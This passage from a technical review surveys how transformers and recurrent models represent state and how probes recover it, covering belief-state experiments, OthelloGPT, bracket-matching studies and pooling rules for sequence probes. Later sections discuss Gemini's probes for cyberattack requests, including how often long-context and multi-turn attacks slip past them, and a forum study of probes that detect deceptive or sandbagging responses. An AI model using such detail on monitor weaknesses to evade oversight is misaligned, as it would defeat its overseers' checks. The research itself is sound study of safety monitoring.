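The drift also limits the model itself, because shallow layers at later positions can't use a result that exists only in deep layers. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues connect this mistake to work by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, in which the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in shallow layers and represented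 a river bank only in deep ones. When the model processes a later question, its shallow layers can access only the ambiguous version. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

A transformer often doesn't need a separate layer for each state update. To find whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones, it can combine neighbouring bits in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. This works whenever several updates can be merged into one without knowing the starting state. Rearrangements can also be merged this way. With three cups in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two amounts to a single rearrangement of all three. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identifies two methods of tracking state in language models trained on rearrangements. One resembles this merging, and the other first uses a parity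 check to rule out some of the possible final arrangements.

| Updates so far | Layers needed, one update per layer | Layers needed, merging in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

When a model merges updates, the best layer to probe still depends on the number of updates, but only logarithmically. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient to recognise regular languages in strings of length n. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with finite memory can check. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

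A model may also avoid intermediate states altogether. Tang and colleagues reasoned that if CodeLlama applied one operation after another across its layers, probes for a box's earlier contents would peak in shallower layers than probes for its final contents. They found no such ordering. The model seemed to gather the relevant operations in parallel once it reached the query. They suspect it can do this because the text names every object it moves, so the model can look up the names instead of working out the state. But this shortcut produces predictable errors, because the model handles removal with a tag that suppresses the object as an answer regardless of the box.

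### Models with a state of fixed size

A recurrent network stores s_t in the same place at every step, so the state doesn't move between layers. Anything from the past that can affect future outputs must be in that state, so a probe on the complete state at one time step has access to everything the network can still use, although a linear probe may not be able to decode it. But a fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of key-digit pairs, and training is slow because a general update rule has to be applied one step at a time.

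State-space models such as Mamba speed up training by making the update linear in the state, s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + b_t. Successive linear updates can be combined into one, as rearrangements can, so the model can process a training sequence in parallel. Mozer and colleagues cite work showing that linearity also makes most such models no more expressive than ordinary transformers. One exception is a version of DeltaNet whose update matrix can have negative eigenvalues. These make parity easy to track, because the model can multiply a stored number by −1 whenever it reads a 1.

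In a state-space model, each layer keeps its own recurrent state and passes only a read-out of it to the next layer. A probe on the read-out can therefore miss information in the recurrent state, much as a probe on a transformer's hidden state can miss information in the cache.

### Training a transformer to summarise its past

In *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), a proof establishes that next-token training doesn't guarantee a belief state in the vector from which the model makes its prediction. In this setting, a vector b_t is a belief state if

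P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | x_1, …, x_t),

so that the earlier tokens add nothing to what b_t already tells about the future. The filler vectors in the recall example fail this test, because they can predict the next filler token perfectly without containing any digits. The same failure can occur when a model learns to predict several tokens at once. These theorems show that it is possible, not that it is common, and OthelloGPT's board is a case where one vector holds most of the state after ordinary training.

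The belief state transformer adds a second transformer that reads the end of the sequence backwards. The model learns to predict the token after a given beginning and the token before a given ending. Since the same vector for the beginning has to work with every possible ending, it must contain a belief state if the predictions are perfect. But training takes a lot of compute because the number of pairs of beginnings and endings grows with the square of the sequence length.

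Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, propose a cheaper method. They train a small auxiliary network alongside the transformer to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token:

ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1}).

This network resembles the transition maps that researchers fit to already trained models, except that its errors also change the hidden states. It has no access to the cache, so in the recall example it would have to predict the vector at K17, including the digit, from the last filler vector and the token K17. It can do this for every key only if the filler vector contains all 50 digits. In general, if both the next-token and next-state predictions are exact, one can start from h_t, predict a token, update the state and repeat. The vector h_t then determines the probability of every possible future,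 which makes it a belief state.

Real training only approximates these conditions. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true state includes the current intersection and the destination. Every model in the table chose legal turns 100% of the time on ordinary test routes.

| Training objective | Same continuation after different routes to the same state | Effective number of dimensions in hidden states | Valid routes despite random detours |
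|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 65% | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens | 64% | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next hidden state | 71% | 52.7 | 95% |

Next-state prediction did best or tied for best on all three measures. Predicting several tokens does not guarantee a belief state, but it produced most of the reduction in dimensions and the same resistance to detours. Having fewer dimensions does not show that the vector contains the right information. Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the learned representations, so it is unclear whether a probe could read the taxi's intersection more accurately after training with next-state prediction.

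Their experiment on children's stories is more relevant to single-frame probes. They trained linear probes on individual hidden states to predict tokens up to 20 steps ahead. Next-state training gave the best long-range predictions and predicted the next token as well as ordinary training did, while the belief state transformer and the multi-token methods did worse on the next token.

The effect of next-state training on model performance varies by task. In Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining numbers to reach a target, next-state training solved 54.8% of problems when predicting one step ahead, compared with 42.3% for the belief state transformer and 33.1% for ordinary training. When predicting eight steps ahead, it solved 58.7%, barely more than the 57.3% for training that predicts several tokens. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, predicting two hidden states ahead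 raised average benchmark accuracy only from 58.82% to 59.21%, while perplexity, a measure of next-token error, worsened from 10.52 to 10.88. The one-step version trained as fast as an ordinary transformer and more than three times as fast as the belief state transformer, which was judged to need too much compute to include in the language-model comparison.

Teoh and colleagues also tested whether the auxiliary network learns a reusable update rule. They trained a two-layer transformer to track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of 12 tokens. The transformer failed on sequences of 36 tokens, but the auxiliary network was more than 95% accurate when it started from the transformer's first hidden state and then ran alone. So the auxiliary network had learned the rule that generalised, but the transformer doesn't use this network in ordinary generation.

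## Cases in which one position's vector is enough

In several small transformers trained to predict the next token, a probe on one position's vector recovers a state that depends on the whole history. This training doesn't guarantee that any single vector will hold the state of the sequence. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they could calculate the correct state at every step.

### Updating a belief by Bayes' rule

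A hidden Markov process has a state that changes at random and emits a letter at each step. An observer sees only the letters and has to infer the state. The main example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) is Mess3, which has hidden states a, b and c and letters A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then emits the letter matching its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

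Before seeing any letters, the observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is A, Bayes' rule changes these probabilities to (0.850, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next letter is B:

1. The state may have moved, so a state with probability p now has probability 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p). This gives (0.7725, 0.1138, 0.1138).
2. The observer multiplies each entry by the probability that the state would emit B, which is 0.075 for a, 0.85 for b and 0.075 for c. This gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085).
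3. Dividing by the total, 0.1632, gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

All three steps fit in one formula. If η is the belief as a row vector and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x, then

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total.

If the letters had arrived as B and then A, the belief would be (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). The belief therefore contains some information about order, which a count of the letters would not. The three probabilities sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after all possible histories form a fractal pattern in that triangle.

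### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-number vectors to predict the next letter of Mess3. They ran it on every possible input of up to ten letters, calculated the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear probe to predict that belief from the final-layer vector at one position. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error was similar when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped every vector to the average belief, at the centre of the triangle.

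Mess3 is an easy case because the whole belief can be calculated from the next-letter probabilities. By the rules above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the current probability of state a, and the same formula holds for each other letter and its corresponding state. A model that predicts the next letter well must therefore have the belief in its final vector in some form. The experiment also showed that a linear probe can read the belief from that vector.

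Shai and colleagues also tested a process where the next letter reveals much less. RRXOR emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the first bit helps predict only the third. The final layer can therefore drop the first bit when predicting the second without making that prediction worse.

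For RRXOR, a linear probe couldn't recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the final one. It succeeded only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers at the same position. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-letter predictions. The probe therefore recovered more than the immediate prediction. But joining four layers gives it at least 256 inputs, and only 2,046 binary strings have between one and ten letters, so overfitting is a bigger risk here. The paper describes held-out and shuffled tests only for Mess3.

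Linear readability isn't mathematically necessary either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Beliefs about several things at once

The number of joint possibilities grows quickly when a state has several parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so the tokens did not explicitly show that there were five processes. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers. If the processes are independent given the tokens, the joint belief is the product of five separate beliefs, and ten numbers are enough, two for each process.

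The transformer learned the smaller representation, with a separate belief about each process. About ten dimensions explained 95% of the variance in its activations, whereas a joint belief about all the processes would have needed 135. The main model's vectors had only 120 numbers, too few for the joint belief's full 242 dimensions, but a model with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain this result. When the processes were linked so that separate beliefs lost some information, the model still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later in training.

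These experiments show where the beliefs are, but they don't test whether the model uses them. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes on the final layer recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the part of the vector that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence. This moved the model's next-token prediction about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new combination of beliefs.

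This is strong evidence that the model uses the beliefs, although Ehrlich and colleagues couldn't steer every process this way. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention computes the beliefs through a modified Bayesian update, and links the modification to specific attention circuits.

### The Othello board

OthelloGPT was an earlier and larger example. Its linear probes could read "mine or yours" but not "black or white". Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then c = m·p, where +1 means black, and a linear probe can't compute this product from m and p.

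Suppose the vector encodes m and p along separate directions and the four combinations are equally common. Since m² = p² = 1, the average of m·c equals the average of p, and the average of p·c equals the average of m. Both are zero, so the colour is uncorrelated with both directions, and no weighted sum of them predicts it better than guessing. But a probe with a hidden layer can compute |m + p| − 1, which equals c in all four cases.

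The 75.0% accuracy of the linear black-or-white probe fits this account. Over a full 60-move game, about 46% of squares are empty on average. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned disc colours at random would be about 73% accurate.

Using "mine" and "yours" helps the model because the rules are then the same for both players, so one set of weights can serve every turn. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that fit this scheme. Some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head alternates between attending to odd and even steps.

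Nanda and colleagues also found a linear direction for the discs that the latest move had just flipped. Subtracting it for one disc reduced the errors in the predicted legal moves from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the altered board. The flips are the difference between the old board and the new one, but an eight-layer transformer can't build the board by applying up to 60 such differences one after another. They call the feature a hint about how the model computes the board but don't give the full mechanism.

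### Changing the rules of the environment

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) asked which features of an environment produce a board-like state. They trained the same eight-layer transformer, with 512-number vectors, on several environments. Some were Othello variants with simpler rules. In "adjacent" placement, a player may put a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and in the "no flips" variants a disc never changes colour. The others were versions of Rayworld, where two discs move at constant velocity across a plane and the model sees each moment as a single row of pixels. In one version, discs disappear for up to 12 frames.

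The probes had to recover the board, or the positions and velocities of both Rayworld discs, from the vector at one position. The researchers fitted the same probes to the raw input history and to an untrained network. In the table, a probe that scores 0 does no better than a guess that ignores the model, and a score of 1 is perfect.

They then tried to change the state. One method makes the smallest change to the vector that makes the linear probe output the desired state. Another uses a small network, the *inverse map*, to predict the model's vector from the simulator's state, then overwrites the vector at one layer with that prediction. The edit score runs from −1, where the model's prediction still matches the original state, to +1, where it matches the edited state.

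| Environment | Probe on raw inputs | Probe on untrained network | Probe on trained model | Edit along probe | Edit by inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement | 0.888 | 0.674 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.581 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
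| Rayworld | 0.305 | 0.738 | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, disappearing discs | 0.216 | 0.608 | 0.907 | +0.02 | +0.51 |

The probes in the table, all linear, score highest on the variant where editing fails most completely. In this variant, which has standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe therefore needs only information about which squares are full, which even an untrained network provides. The trained model doesn't need a separate representation of colour, so an edit has none to change.

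With a multilayer probe, the untrained network reached 0.945 on standard Rayworld, compared with 0.973 for the trained model. Most of the information was available at one position before any training because even random attention weights mix in earlier frames. Training made a larger difference in the version where discs disappear and the model has to carry their positions through frames that don't show them, raising the score from 0.870 to 0.979.

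Standard Othello gives the clearest evidence that the model relies on one position's vector. Edits by the inverse map worked only after the fourth and fifth layers. Brodjian and colleagues also blocked attention between positions from a chosen layer onwards. This raised the prediction loss by only 0.013 nats when they started from the seventh layer and 0.076 from the sixth, but by more than 0.258 from the fifth or earlier. By about the fifth layer, the current position's vector seems to contain nearly everything the model needs to predict the next move.

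Rayworld has no such layer. The inverse map works at most depths, and decoding the intermediate vectors gave a rough version of the next frame by the third layer and most of it by the fifth. The researchers therefore think the inverse map succeeds by writing a partial picture of the next frame, and that the model may never form a separate representation of where the discs are.

Even a successful edit to one position doesn't replace the whole state. In a test of 32 Rayworld cases, the edit score was +0.61 for the next frame but −0.63 one step later, because the model reread the unedited history. The edit lasted only when the researchers rewrote the earlier frames to match it.

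### An agent that sees only the starting layout

Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, tested whether a model can keep track of a room it no longer sees. They used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the grey key". A "blindfolded" transformer was trained to predict the next action from the starting layout, the instruction and the actions so far. This proved too hard, so in half of training they also supplied the layout just before the agent finished. A second transformer received every intermediate layout.

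A multilayer probe was trained to reconstruct the layout after an action from the single vector at that action. The location scores in the table are accuracies, and the others are mean average precision, which gives rare objects as much weight as the common empty cells.

| What the probe predicts | Copying the starting layout | Untrained blindfolded model | Trained blindfolded model | Trained model that sees every layout |
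|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 10.2 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| Object types near the agent | 39.8 | 47.8 | 75.2 | 84.4 |
| Object types in the whole room | 82.2 | 24.4 | 64.4 | 56.6 |

The location result is strong. The starting position and the actions determine the agent's location, and the model needs that location to choose almost every action. But for the whole room, the probe did worse than a baseline that copied the starting layout. Few objects move in this task, so the model can look up most of the room in the starting layout's vector and gains little from copying it into every action's vector.

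Results from the model that saw every layout support this explanation. Its probe had to reconstruct the layout that was input immediately before the action, but scored only 56.6 on the whole room. Attention can retrieve a layout that is one step away, so the action's vector doesn't need to repeat it. The encoder may also have lost some detail when it compressed each layout into one vector.

### Matching brackets

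Results for nested brackets are more mixed. In a sequence such as `( [ {`, the next closing bracket must match the most recently opened one, called the *top of the stack*. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open, here three. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of ten.

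A linear classifier on the final-layer vector identified the type of the top bracket with 100% accuracy, even in sequences longer or deeper than those in training. A linear probe for depth reached a correlation of 0.67 on ordinary test sequences. Within any one part of the sequence, the correlation was only about 0.40 to 0.45, perhaps because depth typically changes between the beginning and end of a sequence, which raises the overall correlation. In harder versions with more bracket types or greater depths, the depth probe's R² was between 0.71 and 0.89, so depth isn't always hard to read.

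The top bracket matters more for prediction than depth does, because it determines which closing bracket is legal. Depth affects what comes next only at the extremes, since the sequence can end only at depth zero and must close a bracket at the maximum depth.

The second attention layer places about 98% or more of its weight on the matching open bracket. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection in the harder versions, accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect. They conclude that the model uses the attention connection and that depth, though decodable, isn't necessary.

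The researchers' other results complicate this conclusion. When they instead removed the directions their probes found from the queries and keys of the attention layer, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The probes read the final layer's output, after all attention has finished. If the researchers also removed the depth direction there, the test could show only whether the output layer uses it.

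They also report that removing the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream did much less damage than blocking attention, and infer that the model uses this information in the attention pattern "rather than the residual stream". But the output layer receives only the final vector at the current position, so the bracket type must pass through that vector. The removal probably left another copy of the information.

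The vector is enough only for identifying the top bracket. With 20 types, identifying one bracket takes about 4.3 bits, while identifying a full stack of ten takes about 43. The remaining brackets are available at earlier positions, and attention can retrieve each one once that bracket reaches the top of the stack.

### Three conditions

In the successful cases, the state is small, the model needs it for nearly every prediction, and the inputs so far determine it.

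A state can be small in this sense even if it has very many possible values. A belief over every arrangement of an Othello board would need 3⁶⁴ − 1 numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰. But the moves determine the board completely, so the belief splits into one belief per square, each of them certain. Two numbers per square are enough, and the total of 128 fits within the 512 numbers in each of OthelloGPT's vectors.

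Hiding part of the input can make the state larger. Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on two interacting agents, then repeated the experiment with one agent's outputs removed from the sequence. An ideal observer needs eight numbers to track the agents separately when both are visible, but about 22 when one is hidden, because the uncertainty about each agent then depends on the other. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the transformers' vectors rose from 16 to 27 on average.

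"Determined" describes the belief, not necessarily the hidden state. After the letters A and B, nobody can know which state Mess3 is in, but everyone who knows its rules will calculate the same probability for each state.

Brodjian and colleagues directly tested the need for the state. They changed Rayworld so that each frame came from a different viewpoint, and the model had to finalize its vector before learning which viewpoint came next. It was therefore no longer enough for the vector to encode the next frame from one angle. In a version with eight pixels per frame, the score for edits along the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the model could consult the whole history after learning the viewpoint. Access to the history seems to remove much of the pressure to build a compact state.

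| Case | Condition that fails | Consequence for one position's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty stored digits, before the query | The next prediction doesn't need them | The digits can stay at their original positions |
| CodeLlama's boxes that the final phrase doesn't name | The answer doesn't need their contents | Linear probes recover little |
| BabyAI's whole room | Most actions need only part of it | The probe does worse than copying the starting layout |
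| RRXOR's belief | Some of it matters only for later predictions | The probe needs all layers at the position |
| Velocity in the encoding of one sharp frame | The input doesn't determine it | No probe can recover it from the frame alone, except where position gives it away |

In all but the last case, the missing information is still in the model's other vectors.

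## Probes that read several time steps

A probe can look for information across time steps by reading several of the model's vectors at once. Suppose each frame's vector encodes only a ball's position. In one clip the ball moves from 3 to 5 in one time step, and in another it moves from 5 to 3. A probe that subtracts the first position from the second gets the ball's velocity, +2 or −2. A probe that averages the two positions gets 4 for both clips, so its output doesn't distinguish them. The information a sequence-conditioned probe can recover therefore depends on how it combines the vectors.

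### Ways of combining the vectors

Let h₁, …, h_k be the vectors in a window, each with d entries. The table covers probes with a single numerical output.

| Probe | Output | Learned numbers | Does the order of the vectors matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear window | w₁·h₁ + … + w_k·h_k + b | kd + 1 | Yes |
| Difference | w·(h_k − h₁) + b | d + 1 | Yes |
| Mean | w·(h₁ + … + h_k)/k + b | d + 1 | No |
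| Maximum | max_j (w·h_j) + b | d + 1 | No |
| Attention with H heads | Σ_i Σ_j a_ij (v_i·h_j) + b | 2Hd + 1 | Only if the probe adds position information |
| Recurrent | w·r_k + b, where r_j = tanh(Ur_{j−1} + Vh_j + c) | n² + nd + 2n + 1 | Yes |
| One-layer transformer | w·u_k + b | about nd + 12n² | Fully only if the probe adds position information |

In the recurrent probe, r_j is a memory of n numbers that the probe updates at each step. The transformer probe first reduces each vector to n numbers, then applies its own transformer layer, and u_k is that layer's output at the last step. The layer has about 4n² weights in its attention and about 8n² in its MLP.

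The linear window probe includes the difference and mean probes as special cases. Setting w_k to w, w₁ to −w and all other weight vectors to zero gives the difference probe, while setting every weight vector to w/k gives the mean probe. With enough data, the window probe should therefore do at least as well as either. With little data it may do worse, because it has more parameters to fit. For ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has 40,961 parameters, while each of the other two has 4,097.

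Computing some quantities requires multiplying an entry from one time step by an entry from another. A linear probe on a window of time steps cannot do this, but a multilayer probe on the same window can approximate such products.

The last column of the table covers reordering the vectors after the model has computed them. If the vectors are frame encodings, a probe that ignores order can't recover the direction of motion, except where position indicates it. Contextual hidden states may each already contain the direction, so such a probe could still recover it.

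### The attention probe step by step

An attention probe learns which steps to read. For each head, it learns a query vector q and a value vector v, then works as follows:

1. It gives each step a score, s_j = q·h_j.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i), which sum to one.
3. It computes what each step would contribute, c_j = v·h_j.
4. It adds up the weighted contributions, Σ_j a_j c_j.
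5. It sums the results from all heads and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid function turns the total into a probability.

For example, if three steps have scores of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If their contributions are −1, −1 and 3, the output is 2.15. A mean probe with the same contributions would output 0.33.

An attention probe uses the same query for every input, so it computes one score per step, whereas attention inside a transformer computes one for every pair of steps. The probe's output is a weighted sum over the steps, so reordering the vectors doesn't change it. The research group EleutherAI adds to each score a learned position term that grows or shrinks steadily along the sequence. If this term is strong enough, a head reads only the last step or only the first. Two such heads with value vectors v and −v compute v·(h_k − h₁), where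 h_k and h₁ are the vectors at the last and first steps, so the probe can distinguish 3 followed by 5 from 5 followed by 3.

An attention probe doesn't need to store earlier vectors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, derive an update that keeps two numbers per head, the current average A and the sum Z of all exp(s_j) so far:

Z_{t+1} = Z_t + exp(s_{t+1}), and A_{t+1} = A_t + [exp(s_{t+1})/Z_{t+1}] · (c_{t+1} − A_t).

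The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text. In this form, the attention probe resembles a recurrent probe with a fixed update rule, and its final result doesn't depend on order. A trained recurrent probe learns its own rule, so it could store the previous position and subtract it from the current one, or carry out a longer calculation that the model itself never did.

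### Finding a short passage in a long text

Researchers often use these probes on language models to classify a whole text when the evidence could be anywhere in it. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the hidden states halfway through the layers of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

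Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
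| Attention in training, maximum for each head in testing | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention dilutes a short request in a long text, as a mean does. In the example above, suppose that 999 steps have a score of 0 and a contribution of −1, and one has a score of 2 and a contribution of 3. That one step now has a weight of 0.7%, and the output falls from 2.15 to −0.97. In Kramár and colleagues' results on long texts, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes flag too much in long texts.

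Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the largest. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a short request stand out. The probe did nearly as well on long prompts as an attention probe that was trained on such prompts and took 22 times the resources to train.

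Some of these rules depend on order even though they contain no position information. The moving average in the table is m_j = ½(w·h_j) + ½m_{j−1}, with m_0 = 0. Scores of 2 and then 4 give a maximum of 2.5, while the reverse order gives 2. The ten-token rule ignores order within a window but depends on which tokens are close together.

Attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the conversation, missed 14%. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, so the pooling rule may not be the cause of the probe's misses.

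Comparisons between probe architectures also depend on how well each probe was trained. In a separate test on the language model Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe of Kramár and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.944 in earlier work. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes.

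EleutherAI found something similar on two smaller Gemma models. Attention probes with eight heads always beat mean probes trained with the same optimiser, AdamW, and usually beat those trained with LBFGS. On one collection of datasets, the attention probes did not clearly beat probes that read only the last token. The fitting must have fallen short, not the architecture, because a strong position term turns an attention probe into a last-token probe. On another collection, single-head attention probes had mixed results against mean probes.

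### A deception probe that depends on the pooling rule

In a 2026 forum report, the pooling rule reversed the apparent effect of an edit. The report's author trained probes on 287 role-playing responses to separate deceptive from honest ones, then tested them on 912 responses to multiple-choice questions, some labelled as sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The vectors came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which processed the responses but hadn't written them.

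| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

For the last column, the author replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer. This raised the whole-response probe's score and lowered the four-token probe's. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval of 0.350 to 0.448. On the original responses, the whole-response probe usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, so someone who had tried only that probe would have reported a reversed detector. The four-token probe scored slightly above chance on the same responses.

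The author fitted a separate probe for each rule, so the result doesn't separate the effect of pooling from the effect of training. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning the labels were based on, so it's unclear what a good probe should have scored. The author chose the four-token window on another model before running this test, but both models belong to the Llama family. The narrower lesson is that an AUROC for a deception probe is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which tokens they averaged in training and in testing.

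### Velocity from noisy positions

A probe has to compare frame encodings to recover velocity, and small errors in the decoded positions can hide the change in position between frames. Suppose the position p_t has variance 1 and a probe decodes it as p_t + e_t, where the error e_t has variance 0.05. The R² for position is about 0.95, close to the scores for LeWM. Let the movement per step, δ, have variance 0.0025, so a typical step is one twentieth of the standard deviation of position.

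1. Subtracting two successive decoded positions gives δ + e_t − e_{t−1}.
2. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, which is 40 times the variance of δ.
3. The best linear prediction of δ from this difference has R² = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.10) ≈ 0.02.

The probe has to multiply the difference by about 0.024 to reach even this score. Using the raw difference as the prediction would give an R² of −39.

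A longer gap helps if the velocity stays constant. Over m steps the ball moves mδ, which has variance m² × 0.0025, while the error is no larger than before. A gap of ten steps therefore gives R² = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10) ≈ 0.71. Fitting a straight line through all eleven positions in that gap would raise R² to about 0.85.

If the velocity changes independently at every step, a longer gap does not help. The total displacement over ten steps includes nine earlier movements that are unrelated to the latest one.

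| Gap in steps | R², constant velocity | R² for the latest movement, independent velocities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the movement. If the errors at the two steps have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 0.10 × (1 − ρ). The one-step R² rises from 0.02 to 0.20 when ρ = 0.9, and falls below 0.02 when ρ is negative.

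In practice, errors in neighbouring frames are likely to be positively correlated, because the frames look alike and an encoder without random components makes the same error every time it receives the same frame. How much of the error cancels depends on how smoothly the encoding changes as the object moves. Frames further apart look less alike, so less of the error cancels and lengthening the gap helps less than the formula suggests.

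### Three frames from the released LeWM models

Zhang and colleagues tried probes on one, two and three consecutive encodings from four released LeWM models. They used ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, and chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation. The scores below are R² for velocity.

| Task and quantity | One encoding | Two | Three | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
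| Push-T, agent | −0.0006 | −0.0013 | −0.0018 | −0.001 |
| Push-T, block | −0.0017 | −0.0023 | −0.0026 | −0.075 |
| Reacher, joints | −0.0016 | −0.0026 | −0.0038 | −0.002 |
| Reacher, fingertip | −0.0014 | −0.0022 | −0.0029 | −0.008 |
| OGBench-Cube, joints | −0.0021 | −0.0028 | −0.0032 | −0.003 |
| OGBench-Cube, block | −0.0026 | −0.0033 | −0.0040 | −0.025 |
| TwoRoom, agent | −0.0020 | −0.0038 | −0.0048 | −0.077 |

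Extra encodings made every score slightly worse, as expected if the probe found no signal and had more weights to fit noise with. Zhang and colleagues state that every probe scored at or below its shuffled-label control, but 16 of the 21 scores are above it. The controls also look odd, because in several rows they are close to the negative of the score from true position alone (for TwoRoom, −0.077 and +0.077), and the paper doesn't explain why. All the velocity scores are practically zero whichever baseline one uses.

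A weak motion signal is one possible cause, but three frames at constant velocity still give an R² of 0.09 in the calculation above. For the R² to fall below 0.005, the object's movement per frame would have to be less than about 1% of the standard deviation of its position. This seems doubtful for TwoRoom, where the dot has to travel from one room to another, unless the frames are very close together.

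Damping could matter in Push-T because the block stops as soon as nobody pushes it, so its movement between earlier frames may be a poor guide to its current velocity. But Zhang and colleagues also trained their own models on Push-T images, and linear probes on three encodings from their LeWM-style baseline had an R² of 0.101 for the block and 0.038 for the agent. With the position codes of their own model, TI-JEPA, the scores were 0.294 and 0.396. Push-T images therefore contain motion that a linear probe can recover, and the choice of encoder makes a large difference.

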